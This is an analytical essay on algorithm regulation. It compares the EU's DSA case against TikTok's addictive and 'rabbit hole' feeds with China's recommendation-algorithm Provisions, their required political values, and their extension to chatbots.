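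On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, which covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. It preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

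The second set, of 6 November, comes closer to the girl's situation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. This can harm vulnerable adults and minors when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that they had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They cited the "SkinnyTok" trend as content that could seem harmless on its own but did damage through repetition.

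Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said the testing did not really need access to the exact algorithm. If that is right, regulators can judge a feed by what it shows people, and whether companies hand over their code matters less in both systems.

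Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for, stop relying on viewing time, and make its controls more accessible. The second demand would change the girl's feed the most, since she never asked for weight-loss videos and only watched them. In September the Commission had also proposed a KIDS Act that would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that clause.

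TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Outsiders cannot yet fully judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. On 30 November the European Commission (2026) still described its finding of a breach as preliminary.

### Fines, suspensions and campaigns

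A final decision could cost TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its parent company, ByteDance, does not publish its revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that it hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025. Six percent of that would be about $11 billion.

The maximum fine in the Provisions is 100,000 yuan, roughly $15,000. In the girl's case, it could apply to a breach of Article 8, on addictive models, but not of Article 18, on minors. Article 32 leaves breaches of Article 18 to other laws, whose penalties can be higher.

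In his DigiChina commentary, Creemers traced the low fines to a legal limit. The CAC wrote the Provisions as a ministry-level rule, and since 1996 Chinese law had capped the fines ministries could impose for business-related breaches of such rules at 30,000 yuan, a sum worth much more then. He expected the amounts to rise after a then-recent revision of the law on administrative penalties. They rose to 100,000 yuan, which is still trivial for ByteDance.

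A fine can come with a suspension of updates, which is a more serious threat because a news or video app with nothing new to show would soon lose users. The CAC also had strong powers before the Provisions existed, and it used them against Toutiao in 2018.

Chinese regulators also work through campaigns, in which they press a whole industry to correct a list of problems by a deadline. The CAC and three other agencies ran one on algorithms from November 2024 to mid-February 2025. Platforms had to check their own systems for information cocoons, manipulated rankings, unfair prices and delivery schedules that endangered couriers, and officials then reviewed the results. The CAC afterwards reported that major platforms had published more about how their algorithms worked and had given users new tools to broaden their feeds. This is the regulator's own account, and the campaign did not produce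 every improvement. Douyin's panel of editable interests, for instance, already existed when Reviglio and Fabbri looked at the app in November 2024.

The campaign took less than three months, while the TikTok investigation has lasted more than two and a half years without a final decision. The Commission has completed other cases. In July 2026 it fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the largest DSA penalty up to that point (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). It also fined Temu, another shopping site, €200 million.

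The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October the Commission accepted an action plan under which Temu must examine whether its recommender systems help to spread illegal goods, and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards work. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. Enforcement therefore continues after the fine, and Temu must show results that the Commission can check.

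The European delay comes partly from the company's right to defend itself. A platform can inspect the Commission's file and answer in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The Provisions set out no comparable procedure of their own. The Chinese method could help the girl with the weight-loss videos years earlier, if officials chose to make her problem a priority.

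## Required values, political control and the question of precedent

Chinese officials can order Douyin to remove harmful videos from a teenager's feed, and they can also tell it what content to promote to all users. The view that the Provisions are an instrument of political control rests mainly on Articles 6, 10, 11 and 14, which cover what platforms may and must recommend.

### What platforms must promote

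Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", and bars them from using recommendations to harm national security or upset the economic or social order. Mainstream values are those the Communist Party endorses, but the Provisions do not list them. The CAC's 2019 draft rules on online content were more concrete, and called for algorithms to steer users to approved material on subjects such as Xi Jinping Thought or the country's economic and social development, according to The Star's *China's Internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'* (2019).

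"Positive energy" began as an internet catchphrase for anything uplifting. *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos* (Lu and Pan, 2022) notes that since 2013 Xi and the state have used it to promote patriotism, moral behaviour and support for official ideology. A video about a courier rescuing six people who had fainted would be an example.

Article 11 requires providers to "vigorously present" content that fits mainstream values on front pages and in hot searches, topic lists and pop-up windows, and to have a way for staff to intervene manually. Sheehan takes this to mean that platforms must adjust their lists of hot topics by hand to reflect government priorities. Article 13 allows platforms to carry news only from organisations within a range set by the state.

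Article 10 bars a platform from recording unlawful or harmful subjects among a user's interests, or from turning them into user tags and recommending content on that basis. Someone who keeps looking for videos on a forbidden subject should therefore not get a feed that caters to it.

Article 14 forbids platforms to use algorithms to create fake accounts and likes, suppress information, or manipulate search rankings and hot topics. This seems to contradict Article 11, which requires them to intervene in the same lists. The two articles are consistent if Article 14 is aimed at platforms that intervene for their own purposes, for example to bury bad news about themselves, rather than for the state's. Article 14 also bans "acts influencing online public opinion", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any ranking that officials dislike.

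The Provisions allow fines for breaches of Articles 10 and 14. Under Article 32, breaches of Articles 6 and 11, which contain the clauses that require promotion, are handled under other laws and rules, so the Provisions set no fine for them.

Writing in China Observers, Brussee explains that these duties follow a classification of online content that the authorities settled on in 2019.

| Class | Examples | Consequences |
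|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Sexually explicit material, "false information", content that harms "national security" | Platforms must stop it spreading and report it; people who spread it can face criminal charges |
| Negative | Vulgar or sensational material, content "violating social mores" | Individuals rarely get into trouble for posting it, but platforms and professional creators can lose their licences if they fail to resist it |
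| Positive | Content that reflects well on the Party, shows off Chinese culture or teaches "taste, style, and responsibility" | Platforms and producers must promote it |

The boundaries of acceptable content are vague and can change suddenly. For example, Brussee notes that pictures of celebrating football fans are normally harmless, but photographs of maskless crowds in Qatar fuelled public frustration during China's strict Covid lockdowns. Regulators judge platforms largely by results, so a company is liable if its algorithm recommends criticism of Xi, whatever precautions it took. Brussee thinks this makes enforcement very effective but also leads companies to censor more than they need to.

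### The case for political control

In his comments for DigiChina, Creemers described ranking as a method of control alongside two more familiar ones, censorship, which removes information, and propaganda, which the state controls directly. He called the draft the CAC's first comprehensive effort to address how platforms present and prioritise content. Because there is now far more online than anyone can read, a post that the algorithm ranks far down the feed is nearly as invisible as a deleted one.

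Creemers did not think the rules gave the state much new power. Propaganda officials were already in constant contact with media organisations, often by phone, and told them what to prioritise. He told Schoenmakers that the draft added "a clear and non-negotiable process". Xi wants the Party to govern through law, which Creemers believes is meant to centralise power and discipline the bureaucracy, not to constrain the state.

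Graham Webster, who worked on DigiChina's translation, thought the rules could matter more. Bundtzen quotes him as saying they could be a "powerful lever" for bringing propaganda and the guidance of public opinion into "this automated realm".

More broadly, Bundtzen accuses China of "hijacking the policy reasoning of digital governance", because it uses the language of user control and safe design while it tightens its hold on public debate. People may switch off personalisation, but they still choose among content the Party accepts. She adds that officials could use tags and logs to monitor the public mood. Article 28, which obliges companies to support inspections with data, makes this plausible, but she gives no example of it happening. She wrongly believes that the law still bans discriminatory tags, but this does not weaken her case, since the final text protects users less than she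 thought.

The Diplomat accepted that the draft addressed real problems and welcomed many of its consumer clauses, but called its requirements on values overreach and a sign of a "paternalistic and authoritarian state". It also criticised the ban on manipulated rankings, arguing that posts can become influential without anyone planning it and that a law can hardly control this.

Triolo offered a milder interpretation. He read Articles 6 and 11, together with the rules on addiction and minors, as an attempt to stop algorithms from doing the kind of damage that some Chinese critics blamed on video games, which they called "spiritual opium". Creemers also saw a paternalistic concern with morality that went beyond politics. Many officials may well have these motives. But even on Triolo's reading, the Party decides what is wholesome, and it can use the same clause to promote a courier's bravery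 or a leader's speech.

Chinese leaders themselves connect the internet with the Party's survival. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, quotes Xi's warning that a Party unable to master the internet will fail "the test of remaining in power over the long term". The quotation appears in a December 2026 article by Zhuang, which Cowhig (2026) published in machine translation as *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*. Zhuang reports that clean-up campaigns removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" between 2021 and 2025. That total covers far more than political speech, and the campaigns enforced many rules besides the Provisions.

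### Official videos on Douyin

The most detailed measurement of official content on Douyin predates the Provisions. Between March and June 2020, Lu and Pan recorded the topics on the app's trending page every hour, and they later collected 50,813 videos linked to those topics. Of the videos that were not about Covid-19, 42.5% came from accounts run by the Party, the government or official media. Ordinary users produced 30.8%, celebrities 14.7% and non-official media 12%.

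Only 33.7% of the official videos met Lu and Pan's definition of propaganda, which was broad enough to include an announcement of traffic restrictions in Beijing. Another 30% were human-interest stories unrelated to the government, and 8.1% were apolitical "positive energy" stories. Lu and Pan suggest that such material may attract an audience for propaganda or distract people from unwelcome subjects, though it may also make official outlets look less authoritative.

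These figures do not prove that Douyin favoured official accounts. The accounts made a great many short, bright videos of a kind that attracts attention. A Stanford research brief, SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, counted 18,684 official accounts on Douyin that produced more than 5 million videos a year in total. Public-security bodies ran nearly a third of these accounts.

Douyin also appears to help the government actively. It has trained the operators of state-affiliated accounts to attract and engage viewers, according to SCCEI. In 2018 it worked with the police ministry to promote a topic calling for support for the police and army. Lu and Pan conclude that some topics probably reach the trending page because the government requests it, not because they are popular.

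Article 11 therefore seems to have turned an existing practice into a legal duty. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement for the period after March 2022 to find out whether the duty changed anything. They would also need to study the personalised feed, because people can use Douyin without opening the trending page.

### Who decides what is harmful in Europe?

The distinction between China regulating content and the EU regulating only systems is hard to maintain. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer at Stanford, explained why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, which appeared before the EU adopted the DSA. A law against amplifying harmful posts still needs someone to define "harmful". Platforms that fear penalties will then demote lawful posts to be safe, just as they delete too much under laws that require removal. Ellen Judson of the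 think tank Demos made a similar point about proposals to change platforms' systems. In a remark that Bundtzen quotes, she said that most of them still "identify where the harmful content is and then act on it".

The DSA is open to this objection. It requires very large platforms to reduce risks to civic debate, among other things, and someone has to judge which content or design creates those risks. The Commission made a provisional judgement of this kind in the TikTok case, and few would dispute its concern about body image. The DSA also allows for a finding that certain political videos damage civic debate, which would be much more controversial.

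Europeans have also considered making algorithms favour some sources over others. Keller mentions a draft German law that would have required platforms to promote diverse voices, and notes that the Commission supported promoting authoritative ones.

The best reply is that the two laws differ in what they demand and who can contest them. The DSA has no counterpart to Article 11, since it does not require platforms to put any political viewpoint on their front pages. Courts can review whether the Commission's decisions respect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Private groups can also go to court, as Bits of Freedom did against Meta. The Provisions let people report companies that break the rules but give them no way to challenge the Party's choice of values. Bundtzen wants elected governments to set the limits of platform regulation, and independent regulators, courts and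 civil society to work within them.

This rebuts the charge that the two laws are equivalent, but it does not resolve Keller's worry about excessive caution. A company that could lose 6% of its turnover has a strong reason to demote lawful but awkward posts, and the people who wrote them may never find out. The EU also falls short of Bundtzen's ideal in one respect, because the Commission is the EU's executive, not an independent regulator.

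Some remedies avoid judging content. Keller discusses "circuit breakers", which would slow any post that spreads very fast, but prefers privacy and competition laws that give users more control over ranking. Bundtzen suggests removing the share button after two rounds of sharing. Such rules can still have uneven effects. Keller points out that a circuit breaker would particularly affect breaking news, such as the video of George Floyd's death.

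The Commission's demand that TikTok stop relying on viewing time is also neutral in this sense, since it would apply equally to cooking videos and weight-loss videos. Article 11 could not be reworded to be neutral, because its purpose is to favour particular content.

### From feeds to chatbots

Chinese regulators soon extended the approach to AI that produces content. Their November 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, required such content to "adhere to the correct political direction". The final 2023 rules on generative AI were significantly less restrictive than the draft, but they still require chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values".

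Article 17 of the generative AI rules explicitly carries over the registry by requiring providers to file under the Provisions. The link between the two sets of values duties is weaker because, although the Provisions also mention socialist core values in their opening article, much the same language appears throughout Chinese internet regulation.

Rules that require certain values are harder to follow with a chatbot than with a feed, which arranges existing posts and lets staff pin an approved story to the top. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and the 2023 draft would have made its provider legally responsible as the "producer" of that answer. Brussee reported that some companies responded by citing only domestic sources, while others restricted what people could ask.

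Officials check chatbots more closely than feeds and test them before release. According to Bit Wise, companies must also submit a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and their rules for labelling training data. The CAC does not publish what it tests, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that controlling content was the top priority.

More recent reports describe a similar mixture of aims. Companies must show how their products avoid 31 categories of risk, including discrimination, psychological harm and violations of core socialist values, according to a summary of WIRED's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a campaign against false information, impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors. It reports that the CAC announced in September 2026 that review of training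 data and output had been tightened for Doubao, Qwen and other leading chatbots.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba were removing user-created AI characters altogether before rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July. This fits Brussee's expectation that strict liability makes companies cautious.

Outsiders can see little of the testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found them for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

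Vetting has not made every Chinese model answer in the government's favor. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, describes mixed results from a test in which the company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in several languages. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. However, the Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and a company may add filters there that a foreign tester would not encounter.

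### What kind of precedent?

Brussee treats the Provisions as a precedent for choosing values. A feed that maximises engagement already serves the company's interest in keeping people on the app, so it isn't neutral even if the government leaves it alone. He concludes that Europe, like Xi in 2019, needs to think about which values algorithms should convey, and that it should choose ones consistent with liberty, accountability and equality. He names the EU's AI Act, then still being negotiated, as the test of whether Europe could do this.

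He is right that engagement is not a neutral standard, despite Zhang Yiming's claims about Toutiao. But that does not mean the state should choose a replacement. It could instead require platforms to let users choose one, which is closer to what Keller and Bundtzen recommend.

Sheehan is more interested in the regulatory tools. Disclosure requirements, audits and technical standards can serve "authoritarian controls on speech" in one country and democratic oversight in another, so foreign governments can study how well they work without sharing China's aims. A European registry would not need an equivalent of Article 11, but the history of the Chinese registry is still a reason for care, because regulators were extending it to chatbots within about a year and a half of its launch and later added the pre-release tests.

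Several analysts expected Chinese ideas to spread. Toner thought other countries would probably adopt whichever elements succeeded. In early 2022, Sheehan told WIRED that the ideas "could ripple out". The article, *China Is About to Regulate AI—and the World Is Watching*, predicted the most influence in countries with strong ties to China, such as Pakistan. It also quoted Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, who called the values rules "geared towards benefiting the regime". The spread of those rules would be the kind of precedent that Bundtzen fears. Sheehan later concluded that becoming a global model was only a "nice-to-have" for Beijing and did not drive the regulations.

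None of these authors presents the Provisions as a precedent for deciding which values AI systems in general should have. Brussee comes closest, because he moves from recommendation algorithms to chatbots and the AI Act, but he does so in a short article for China Observers, not in a MERICS study. Applying his argument to the values that developers train into a model is an inference. The best support for it is that Chinese regulators took a similar step when they required chatbots to reflect socialist values. The comparison is imperfect because Douyin users can switch off personalised recommendations and keep using the app, but nobody can use a trained model without its values.
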